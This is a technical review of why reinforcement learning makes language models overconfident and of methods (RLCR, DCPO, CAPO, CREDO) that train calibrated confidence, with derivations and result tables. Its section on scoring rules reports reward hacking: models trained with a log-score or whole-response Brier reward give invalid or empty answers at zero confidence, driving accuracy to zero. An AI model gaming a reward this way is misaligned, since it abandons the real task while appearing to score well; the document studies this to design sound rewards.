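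The penalty thus selects the optimum that preserves the original variety. Mroueh's result assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training solves each step exactly. He tested its predictions about success rates but not about variety.

Without the penalty, the outcome depends on the path training takes. In the simplest case, a model has a separate adjustable score for each response, and a higher score means a higher probability. The average update to a response's score is then proportional to

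$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - p\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the current success rate. Suppose correct response A has a probability of 0.4, correct response B has 0.1, and wrong responses have 0.5. The updates for A and B are proportional to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A's score rises four times as fast, so A pulls further ahead of B even though both earn the full reward. A real model's responses share parameters, so its updates are less tidy, but the example shows how training can concentrate probability without any need for it in the reward.

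Ma and colleagues' confidence figures suggest that this kind of concentration does occur. If a model only stopped producing wrong responses, its average token probability would barely change. If 30% of its responses were correct at first, removing the rest would multiply the probability of each correct one by 3.3. For a 500-token response, that would raise the geometric mean of the token probabilities from 0.880 to only 0.882.

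They report a rise from about 0.88 to above 0.98. If they averaged over tokens in this way, most of the rise must have come from the model settling on particular steps and wordings. Correct responses may have been more probable from the start, but accuracy rose by only 15 points, so their larger share could explain only a little of the change.

Other results are consistent with this. Jin and colleagues found that confidence rose less when they kept entropy higher. *Know When You're Wrong* cites a study by Matsutani and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning concentrated a model's reasoning in fewer paths, while supervised fine-tuning spread it over more.

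Concentration harms calibration only if it also occurs on questions the model gets wrong. Training directly on questions the model never solves can't cause this, because a group without a correct response produces no reward signal. As expected, when Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the success rate barely changed on questions the model had never solved at the start. Any rise in confidence on such questions has to come from training on other questions.

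### A ranking objective without a guarantee

Wang, Lou and colleagues explain the loss of ranking ability within questions by rewriting GRPO's update. Let $\ell(o)$ be the average log-probability per token of response $o$, which is higher for more confident responses. Without the Kullback–Leibler penalty and the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's update approximately follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\,\nabla \ell(o_i)\right]$$

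where $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward. The sum over single responses can be rearranged into a sum over pairs, apart from a constant factor:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)\,\bigl(\nabla \ell(o_i) - \nabla \ell(o_j)\bigr)\right]$$

Pairs with equal rewards contribute nothing. In every other pair, the update raises the log-probability of the right response relative to the wrong one. GRPO therefore widens the average log-probability gap between right and wrong responses, at least among the responses sampled.

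AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the average gap is a surrogate for it that is easier to optimise. A surrogate is consistent if fully optimising it always brings AUROC to its best value too. Wang, Lou and colleagues prove that the average gap is not consistent. Multiplying all the scores by an ever larger constant increases the average gap without limit but doesn't change the order of any pair.

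A wider average gap can even go with a worse ranking:

| | Right responses, log-probability | Wrong responses, log-probability | Average gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.20, −0.30 | −0.40, −0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| After | −0.10, −0.30 | −0.25, −1.50 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

One wrong response has become much less probable, which widens the average gap. The other has overtaken one of the right responses.

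The theorem shows that GRPO needn't improve ranking, but it doesn't predict a decline. Ma and colleagues, for example, found that AUROC rose on all three programming tests, although they measured it across questions rather than within each one.

Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute the decline to GRPO overfitting easy questions and making both right and wrong responses more probable. They don't report perplexity separately for right and wrong responses. A rise in both probabilities isn't enough to explain the decline, because ranking gets worse only if some wrong responses overtake right ones in probability.

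Jin and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. They found that the gap between right and wrong responses narrowed, although GRPO's update should widen it. One possible reason is that the theorem describes an update on a fixed set of responses, whereas the model then produces new ones. Wrong responses that training has made improbable rarely appear again. Those that still appear are the ones training failed to suppress, so they may be about as probable as the right ones. AUROC could then fall on new responses even if the model ranked the old ones better than before.

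Changing the objective reversed the trend, and AUROC rose during training. Wang, Lou and colleagues replaced the average gap with a logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-t/\tau})$, where $t$ is the gap for one pair and $\tau$ sets how smooth the loss is. This loss puts the most weight on pairs in the wrong order and little on pairs that are already well separated.

Their method also filters out correct responses that look like lucky guesses and wrong ones that look nearly right. Adding only the filter to GRPO did not improve AUROC, so the new loss appears to be necessary for the gain. That doesn't show what caused the original decline, because a loss that trains ranking directly could improve AUROC regardless of what had lowered it.

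### Matching frequencies and maximising reward

*Know When You're Wrong* attributes overconfidence to the difference between maximum likelihood and reward maximisation. Cross-entropy training pushes a model to match the frequencies in the data, while reinforcement learning pushes it towards actions with higher reward. The paper argues that an action with even a slight advantage gains probability at each update until the model is nearly certain of it.

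On a single question with a fixed answer, near-certainty in the right answer is no fault. The argument needs questions that the model can't tell apart. Suppose a model faces many questions that look alike to it. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. As in the earlier cross-entropy example, maximum likelihood trains the model to give answer A 60% of the time. But if the model gives answer A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

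$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$.

Before reinforcement learning, the model's agreement confidence would therefore be calibrated. If training then maximized the reward, the model would always answer A. The accuracy of a single sampled response would rise from 52% to 60%, but confidence would rise to 100%. GRPO pushes the model in this direction whether or not it divides by the standard deviation, which here changes only the speed.

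This fixes the weakness in Ma and colleagues' proposition. When the model can't tell questions apart, always giving the most likely answer earns more reward than mixing answers, but full confidence in that answer isn't justified. In their setting, the model would avoid the error by learning more about each question, but here it can't.

The experiments in *Know When You're Wrong* fit this account in an unexpected way. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and seven tasks, with 5,000 training examples for each. On multiple-choice and classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. On mathematics and trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

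The GRPO run rewarded these yes-or-no judgements as well as the answers. A judgement earned 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. To maximise that reward, a model should always say "Yes" when its answer has more than a 50% chance of being right and "No" when it has less. Its confidence should therefore jump from 0 to 1 as its accuracy passes about 50%.

That is close to what happened on TriviaQA. The researchers sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table lists accuracy and then average confidence for the middle groups.

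| Group | Starting model | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.9%, 0.234 | 16.7%, 0.000 | 15.2%, 0.228 |
| 4 | 34.3%, 0.977 | 30.2%, 0.000 | 23.3%, 0.312 |
| 5 | 45.4%, 1.000 | 44.4%, 0.011 | 44.0%, 0.457 |
| 6 | 59.5%, 1.000 | 66.6%, 0.959 | 63.8%, 0.644 |
| 7 | 73.8%, 1.000 | 79.5%, 1.000 | 81.3%, 0.784 |

The starting model's confidence jumped too early, at an accuracy of around 30%. GRPO moved the jump to between 44% and 67%. The paper calls this shift interesting but doesn't connect it to the reward. When the model also received documents, the jump came between 53% and 77%, slightly later than expected.

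The GRPO model was therefore underconfident about some answers and overconfident about others. Its confidence was almost zero for a group of answers that were right 44% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning made confidence rise gradually with accuracy, because cross-entropy on "Yes" and "No" labels is the log score, a proper scoring rule.

The experiment usefully compares two ways to train the same judgement, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary RLVR, which doesn't train that judgement. Average ECE over the seven tasks fell from 0.163 in the starting model to 0.135 after GRPO and 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show GRPO making calibration worse. The starting model had already been through a round of GRPO, and the experiment can't show what effect that had.

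One of the paper's other results doesn't fit its theory well. The paper assumes that nearly all modern models finish training with reinforcement learning, but GLM-4-9B had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification tasks. If GLM-4-9B did too, finishing with reinforcement learning doesn't always leave large calibration errors.

*Know When You're Wrong* proposes a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to reduce overconfidence. For mathematics and trivia, the model trains on its own correct responses rather than on solutions from the dataset. Training on the original GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own responses raised it to 94.6%. The training data also include responses labelled right or wrong, so that the model learns to judge its answers.

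Fine-tuning made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to retrieve documents. In one test, the model retrieved documents only if its confidence was below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered retrieval only from 25% to 31%, because few confidences fell between those values. After fine-tuning, a threshold of 0.7 triggered retrieval on 58% of questions and gave 95% of the accuracy gain from always retrieving.

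### Reward models that prefer confident wording

An older explanation concerns RLHF, where a learned reward model scores the responses. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that such reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, even if nothing else differs.

They first compared two models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with their versions from before preference training. On CommonsenseQA, the earlier versions gave a wider range of confidence scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top.

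To test the reward models, they took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a dataset that labels the better response in each pair. They added a confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The table shows the results for the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

| Comparison | Choice | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Better response, high or low confidence | High confidence | 97% |
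| Worse response, high or low confidence | High confidence | 87% |
| Worse or better response, no confidence added | Worse response | 8% |
| Worse response with high confidence, better response with low | Worse response | 59% |

In the first two rows, the model compared two copies of the same response. When the responses differed in quality, adding misleading confidence scores made it prefer the worse one in most pairs. A DPO model used as a reward model had a weaker bias, choosing the copy with the high confidence score in about 60% of identical pairs.

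Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, PPO with this reward model had an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than ordinary PPO. Changing the reward model's preference changed the trained model's confidence, which is stronger evidence of a cause than the reward model's bias alone.

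A rule-based checker can't have this bias, because it checks only the final answer. The spillover described earlier can still reinforce confident wording, but only if that wording tends to accompany right answers.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Mroueh notes that developers may use a language model as the judge when no reference answer exists, and such a judge could give confident wording higher scores. Many released models have also gone through preference training before or after RLVR, so the confidence scores they state may be too high because of that training.

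### Experiments that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change one part of training and keep the starting model, the questions and the prompt that asks for confidence the same.

| Proposed cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to guess | Add a penalty for wrong answers and allow abstention in training, then require an answer to every test question | Confidence falls even in the required answers |
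| Credit spilling over to confident wording | Ask for a confidence figure in training, with and without updating its tokens | Stated confidence rises less without the updates |
| Concentration on a few responses | Add a Kullback–Leibler penalty or entropy term and compare models at equal accuracy | Token probabilities and agreement rise less on wrong answers |
| GRPO's ranking surrogate | Track AUROC on a fixed set of the starting model's responses as well as on new ones | AUROC falls on both sets |
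| Reward maximisation | Train on questions the model can't distinguish, with cross-entropy or a 0/1 reward | Confidence matches frequencies only with cross-entropy |
| Biased reward model | Replace a rule-based checker with a learned reward model | Stated confidence rises more with the reward model |

If AUROC fell only on new responses in the fourth experiment, the likelier explanation would be that training removes the wrong responses that were easiest to recognise.

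The fifth experiment could use invented facts, such as the birthplaces of fictional people. The answer would be one town for 60% of the names and another town for the rest, and nothing in a name would indicate which. Each name would appear only once, so the model couldn't memorise the answers. Researchers could train a pretrained model on these facts with cross-entropy until it gave the first town about 60% of the time, then apply GRPO to new names from the same set.

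If reward maximisation is the cause, agreement should rise towards 100% while the first town remains right for only 60% of the names. A second version could add a clue that reveals the right town, which should raise both agreement and accuracy. Asking the model for its confidence in both versions would show whether stated confidence follows agreement. If stated confidence stayed near 60% without the clue while agreement reached 100%, overconfidence in stated numbers would need a separate explanation.

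## Whether better calibration costs accuracy

Studies disagree on how much accuracy a model loses when reinforcement learning also trains it to report accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues report that adding a reward for accurate confidence lowered accuracy on familiar questions by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues report that the same method lowers accuracy by several percentage points in competition mathematics, and they argue that accuracy and calibration conflict as training goals.

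The experiments suggest that the simplest method of improving calibration reduces accuracy somewhat in mathematics and programming, but other methods mostly avoid the loss. The proof that calibration and accuracy conflict in general leaves out half of the effect it is meant to measure.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

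$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

A model might seem able to exploit this reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0, which avoids any penalty. But if an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. A model whose stated confidence matches its chance of being correct therefore receives more reward for an answer that is more likely to be correct, and none for a deliberate mistake.

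The choice of scoring rule matters. If the log score replaces the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct gets an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for many attempts.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward, Brier score | Expected reward, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
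| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the log score is added to a reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a higher reward than a real attempt, unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

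The failure also occurred in a toy task, where a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained with the log score did this almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. The failure did not occur on HotpotQA, where the model reached 59.5% accuracy with the log score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

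The theorem describes the best behaviour under the reward, but not how well training finds it. At a stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. This difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas under a plain correctness reward it is always 1. A model that accurately reports low confidence on hard problems therefore gets a weaker training signal for solving them.

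### Accuracy in the original experiments

Damani and colleagues trained RLCR and plain RLVR from the same pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same two training sets. Of the 20,000 HotpotQA questions, a third lacked both of the paragraphs needed for the answer and another third lacked one. The 15,000 Big-Math problems all had numerical answers. The researchers sampled 32 responses per question and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

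The table compares RLCR with plain RLVR and with the RLVR model paired with a classifier. The classifier was a second 7-billion-parameter model that read each question and response and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Trained on | Method | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
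| HotpotQA | RLVR with classifier | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |
| Big-Math | RLVR | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 |
| Big-Math | RLVR with classifier | 72.9%, 0.10, 0.78 | 52.5%, 0.33, 0.55 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |
| Big-Math | RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2%, 0.08, 0.78 | 43.8%, 0.18, 0.66 |

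RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by 0.9 points. With 1,000 test questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. HotpotQA results were similar with two other starting models. RLCR's accuracy was 61.3% against 61.7% when starting from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, and 61.8% against 62.7% when starting from Qwen3-8B. RLCR was slightly less accurate in all four comparisons on familiar questions, which hints at a real loss of up to a point.

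The Qwen3-8B comparison is a weak test of whether better calibration reduces accuracy. Plain RLVR had raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over the starting model, so there was little gain for RLCR to lose.

The classifier can improve confidence estimates without reducing accuracy, because it is a second model that only reads the answers and can't change them. On familiar mathematics, it also ranked answers better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67). But it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions, and it doubles the number of large models to run.

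On HotpotQA, the plain RLVR model's average answer-token probability already helped separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.72, higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence, although it was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. In mathematics its AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance, so it isn't a dependable substitute for RLCR's stated confidence.

RLCR can also make a model underconfident. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA answered 91.3% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was under 0.09, so most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. The model's confidence still separated right from wrong answers far better than plain RLVR's did, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50.

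The improvement came mostly from the reward, not from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its accuracy was 61.7%. Asking the plain RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The analysis also more than doubled the average length of RLCR responses, from 113 tokens to 249, compared with 92 for RLVR.

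The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. At test time they told the model never to abstain. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1% and its ECE was 0.31, slightly below plain RLVR's 0.37. Since accuracy barely differed from plain RLVR's, the model must have been a little less confident, as the incentive-to-guess explanation predicts. It learned much less than the RLCR model did about how likely its answers were to be right.

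The largest accuracy loss in the table followed a supervised warm-up. Damani and colleagues found that the mathematics model wrote generic analyses, so they fine-tuned it before RLCR on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

They first suspected that the model had forgotten earlier skills, but its responses showed that it often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there for questions unrelated to mathematics, accuracy rose to 49.8% and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit and is weak evidence of a conflict between accuracy and calibration.

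### Larger losses in mathematics and programming

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, using the same problems as for plain GRPO. RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy over five mathematics tests. GRPO averaged 60.4% when the prompt asked only for an answer and 57.4% when it also asked the model to state its confidence.

The lower GRPO figure is the closer match because RLCR's responses also include a confidence. But only RLCR was trained to give one. Asking for a confidence puts a model without that training at a disadvantage, as it lowered the starting model's accuracy from 49.0% to 46.4%. The true loss of accuracy from RLCR in this experiment is probably between the two measured gaps, 0.9 and 3.9 points.

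The average also hides a split between easier and harder tests.

| Test set | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, confidence requested | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |

When both models were prompted with the same request for confidence, RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three tests and less accurate on the two AIME exams. Each AIME result is based on 120 responses. Even if the responses were independent, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the 7.2-point drop on AIME 2024 is weak evidence by itself.

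Their other runs are stronger evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy compared with GRPO. RLCR was less accurate on all five mathematics tests for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, and on all three programming tests for Qwen3-8B. Among tests of reasonable size, the gap was largest for Llama on MATH-500, where GRPO raised accuracy from 21.4% to 36.3% and RLCR raised it only to 28.8%. Random variation in which 500 problems were chosen is unlikely to explain that gap, but a second training run might have produced a different one.

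Several differences could explain why Damani and colleagues saw smaller losses in accuracy, though no experiment varies them one at a time. Damani and colleagues started mainly from a pretrained model, sampled 32 responses per question instead of 8, and trained on reading questions as well as mathematics. Their version of RLCR also included the written analysis, whereas Ma and colleagues asked only for a number after the answer.

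### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the stated confidence also affects how training updates the reasoning. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, with seven stating 90% confidence and one stating 10%. Plain GRPO learns nothing from this group. RLCR gives each of the seven a reward of −0.81 and the other −0.01. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the response stating 10% gets an advantage of +0.70, and training reinforces its faulty reasoning along with its appropriately low confidence.

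Ma and colleagues designed Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) to prevent this. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The advantage for tokens before the marker depends only on whether the answer is correct, while the advantage for tokens after it depends only on how accurate the confidence is. Yaldiz and colleagues similarly use a separate loss for the decision token.

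The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target:

$$R_c = -\,\bigl|c - t\bigr|, \qquad t = \lambda\,\bar{a} + (1-\lambda)\,a$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, $\bar{a}$ is the share of correct responses in the group, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main runs. If three of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.69 for a correct response and 0.19 for a wrong one. The group share varies less from sample to sample than a single outcome does, which makes the training signal steadier.

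For each of the three methods, the table gives accuracy and then ECE, both averaged over the tests. The Qwen3-8B mathematics row uses the GRPO results obtained with the request for confidence.

| Starting model and tests | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 51.4%, 0.287 | 48.2%, 0.186 | 51.5%, 0.175 |
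| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 14.1%, 0.550 | 10.6%, 0.334 | 14.1%, 0.315 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3%, 0.217 | 59.8%, 0.140 | 64.5%, 0.135 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy in every row, including the first, where GRPO reached 60.4% without being asked for its confidence. DCPO's ECE was slightly lower than RLCR's throughout. Its responses were about as long as GRPO's, at roughly 1,290 tokens.

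To find out which parts of DCPO mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from the Qwen3-8B mathematics run.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| Without each response's own outcome in the target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| Without the group share in the target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| Without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Merging the advantages lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled ECE. But removing the group share also lowered accuracy, by 2.1 points, even though that change affects only the reward for the confidence tokens. Either the confidence reward still influences the answers, which is possible because all tokens share the same model parameters, or results vary by about two points from run to run. Both explanations make the 3.5-point drop less clear evidence for keeping the advantages separate.

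In a related test, Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and applied a Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence tokens. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69. Separating the two rewards brought no benefit in this test, though the researchers trained confidence after accuracy instead of alongside it. When they applied the same Brier reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero, because an empty answer with zero confidence gets the best possible score.

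DCPO's reward also has a theoretical flaw. It uses the absolute distance between stated confidence and a target, which is not a proper scoring rule, although the proof that DCPO yields calibrated confidence assumes one. Suppose 70% of a model's responses to a question are right and it can't tell which. With a large group, the target is 0.85 for the right responses and 0.35 for the wrong ones. Stating 0.85 every time minimises the average distance, because most responses have that target. Squared distance would make 0.70 the best choice. On a question with a 30% success rate, the best choice under DCPO is 0.15. The reward therefore pushes confidence too high on questions the model usually gets right and too low on the others.

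### Whether the two goals conflict

Ma and colleagues explain RLCR's losses in accuracy with a proof about gradients, the directions of change in a model's parameters that increase an objective fastest. They claim that when a model is overconfident, the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

The argument concerns a single question and starts from the assumption that right responses have higher confidence on average than wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes right responses more common, so average confidence goes up. Confidence was already too high, so on this argument the increase makes calibration worse.

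However, the same step also raises accuracy, and calibration depends on the gap between confidence and accuracy. The appendix defines calibration error using the model's accuracy, which changes with its parameters, but calculates the gradient as if only confidence changed.

The following correction is an original calculation, not a result from the paper. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy on the question, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be its average stated confidence on right and wrong responses. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ towards higher accuracy multiplies the probability of each right response by $1 + \varepsilon(1-p)$ and of each wrong one by $1 - \varepsilon p$. Accuracy and average confidence then change by

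$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = \varepsilon\,p(1-p), \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = \varepsilon\,p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

and the gap between confidence and accuracy changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \varepsilon\,p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0 - 1)$$

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so $m_1 - m_0$ can't exceed 1 and the change is never positive. Training for accuracy therefore narrows an overconfident model's gap on that question.

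If a model gets 40% of its responses right and states an average confidence of 0.95 on the right ones and 0.90 on the wrong ones, its overall average confidence is 0.92, which is 0.52 above its accuracy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, accuracy rises by 0.024 and average confidence by only 0.0012, so the gap shrinks. Calibration would seem to get worse if we counted only the rise in confidence.

Like the original proof, the correction assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. It applies to verbalised confidence, because making a response more common doesn't change the number written in it. But when confidence is measured by token probability, reinforcing a response raises its probability and therefore its confidence, so the gap can widen. The result also concerns only the average gap, so AUROC can fall while the gap narrows.

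Training can still reduce accuracy if it lowers average confidence by making high-confidence responses rarer. Those responses are more often right, so accuracy falls in proportion to $m_1 - m_0$. In the example, the loss is tiny because confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong responses. A model can avoid the loss entirely by keeping its answer and stating lower confidence.

RLCR uses a Brier term, which scores each response on its own outcome, instead of the calibration error in the proof. If all responses to a question state the same confidence $q$, the Brier term favours right answers over wrong ones by $2q - 1$. It therefore helps accuracy when $q$ is above 50% and works against it when $q$ is below 50%. The proof was meant to explain the case of an overconfident model that states 90% for everything, and in that case the Brier term and the correctness term both favour right answers.

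The low-confidence case is a more plausible source of the accuracy loss. Once a model has learned to state 10% confidence on hard problems, the Brier term cancels most of the reward for solving them. Stated confidence can then affect the reward more than correctness does. A wrong answer at 50% confidence scores 0.24 less than a wrong answer at 10%, while a correct answer at 10% scores only 0.20 more than a wrong one at 10%. Llama's results fit this explanation. It solves few competition problems, and its average accuracy gain from RLCR was only about 40% of its gain from GRPO. A direct test would compare RLCR and GRPO on training problems sorted by difficulty.

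### Training the ranking of responses

Wang, Lou and colleagues' method, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), sets each response's advantage with the logistic ranking loss described earlier and does not use stated confidence.

For every pair of a right and a wrong response, CAPO pushes the right one up and the wrong one down, with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{d/\tau}}$$

where $d$ is the right response's average log-probability per token minus the wrong one's, and $\tau$ is a smoothing constant. With $\tau$ at 0.5, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.40, and a pair in the wrong order by the same amount gets 0.60. A right response therefore earns the largest advantage when the model thought it less likely than the wrong ones. Every pair still pushes in the direction of higher accuracy, so the objective has no separate calibration term to compete with it.

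On AIME 2025, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a within-question AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.63 for its conventionally trained baseline. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.79, compared with 0.54 for its baseline. Accuracy across six mathematics tests was similar to or better than GRPO's. Three earlier methods for reducing GRPO's overconfidence performed worse, and one of them, SimKO, lost about 12 points of accuracy on an AMC test.

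Without CAPO's filter for lucky guesses and near misses, the model's outputs became steadily more random, and accuracy stalled early or fell. Training the ranking alone could therefore have hurt accuracy.

Better ranking can also raise accuracy when a model answers each question several times. Wang, Lou and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem, added up the confidence behind each distinct answer and chose the answer with the highest total. On two years of AIME, the larger CAPO model solved 23 of 60 problems (38.3%) and the GRPO model solved 20 (33.3%). The advantage is uncertain because the gap is only three problems. Damani and colleagues found a similar benefit for RLCR. Over seven test sets, votes weighted by stated confidence beat an ordinary majority vote.

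The CAPO paper doesn't compare the method with RLCR or DCPO, and it reports no ECE. Its results show better ranking with no visible loss of accuracy, but they don't show whether the probabilities match how often the answers are right.

### A comparison on equal terms

The most direct comparison comes from Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO on the same data and repeated each run with three random seeds. They tested the mathematics models on seven test sets and the programming models on four. They were proposing their own method, but had no obvious stake in how the other three ranked.

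| Method | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Programming accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in programming. Both losses are a little under twice their standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three seeds. The loss was clearer when models trained on programming were tested on mathematics, where RLCR scored 51.5% and GRPO 56.4%. When models trained on mathematics were tested on programming, RLCR scored slightly higher than GRPO. Given these results and those of Ma and colleagues, the best estimate is that RLCR lowers this model's accuracy by two or three points.

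DCPO again kept its accuracy, but its calibration improved much less than in the original paper. Its ECE in mathematics was no better than GRPO's, although its AUROC was higher. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an estimated average confidence of about 94% for DCPO and 91% for GRPO. The absolute-distance reward pushes confidence up on questions a model usually answers correctly, though the experiment can't show that this caused DCPO's higher confidence.

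Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to asking for confidence as a written number. Models trained this way use only a few values, so right and wrong answers often get the same one. They instead averaged all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the plain GRPO model, this raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864, higher than for the stated confidence of either RLCR or DCPO. The method required no further training, so accuracy stayed the same. ECE hardly improved, from 0.199 to 0.192.

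Confidence Readout (CREDO) reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis, its confidence is the probability of the high-confidence token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. This number varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can correct it directly by minimising its squared distance from a target. As in DCPO, the target mixes the response's own outcome with the group's success rate. Using squared distance removes DCPO's bias towards extremes but leaves a milder bias that pulls each response's confidence towards the average for the question.

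CREDO also uses confidence when training for accuracy. It gives extra weight to responses whose outcome was surprising, such as a wrong answer given with high confidence or a right one given with low confidence. In a single mathematics run, it reached 75.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094. Without the extra weighting, accuracy was 72.1%.

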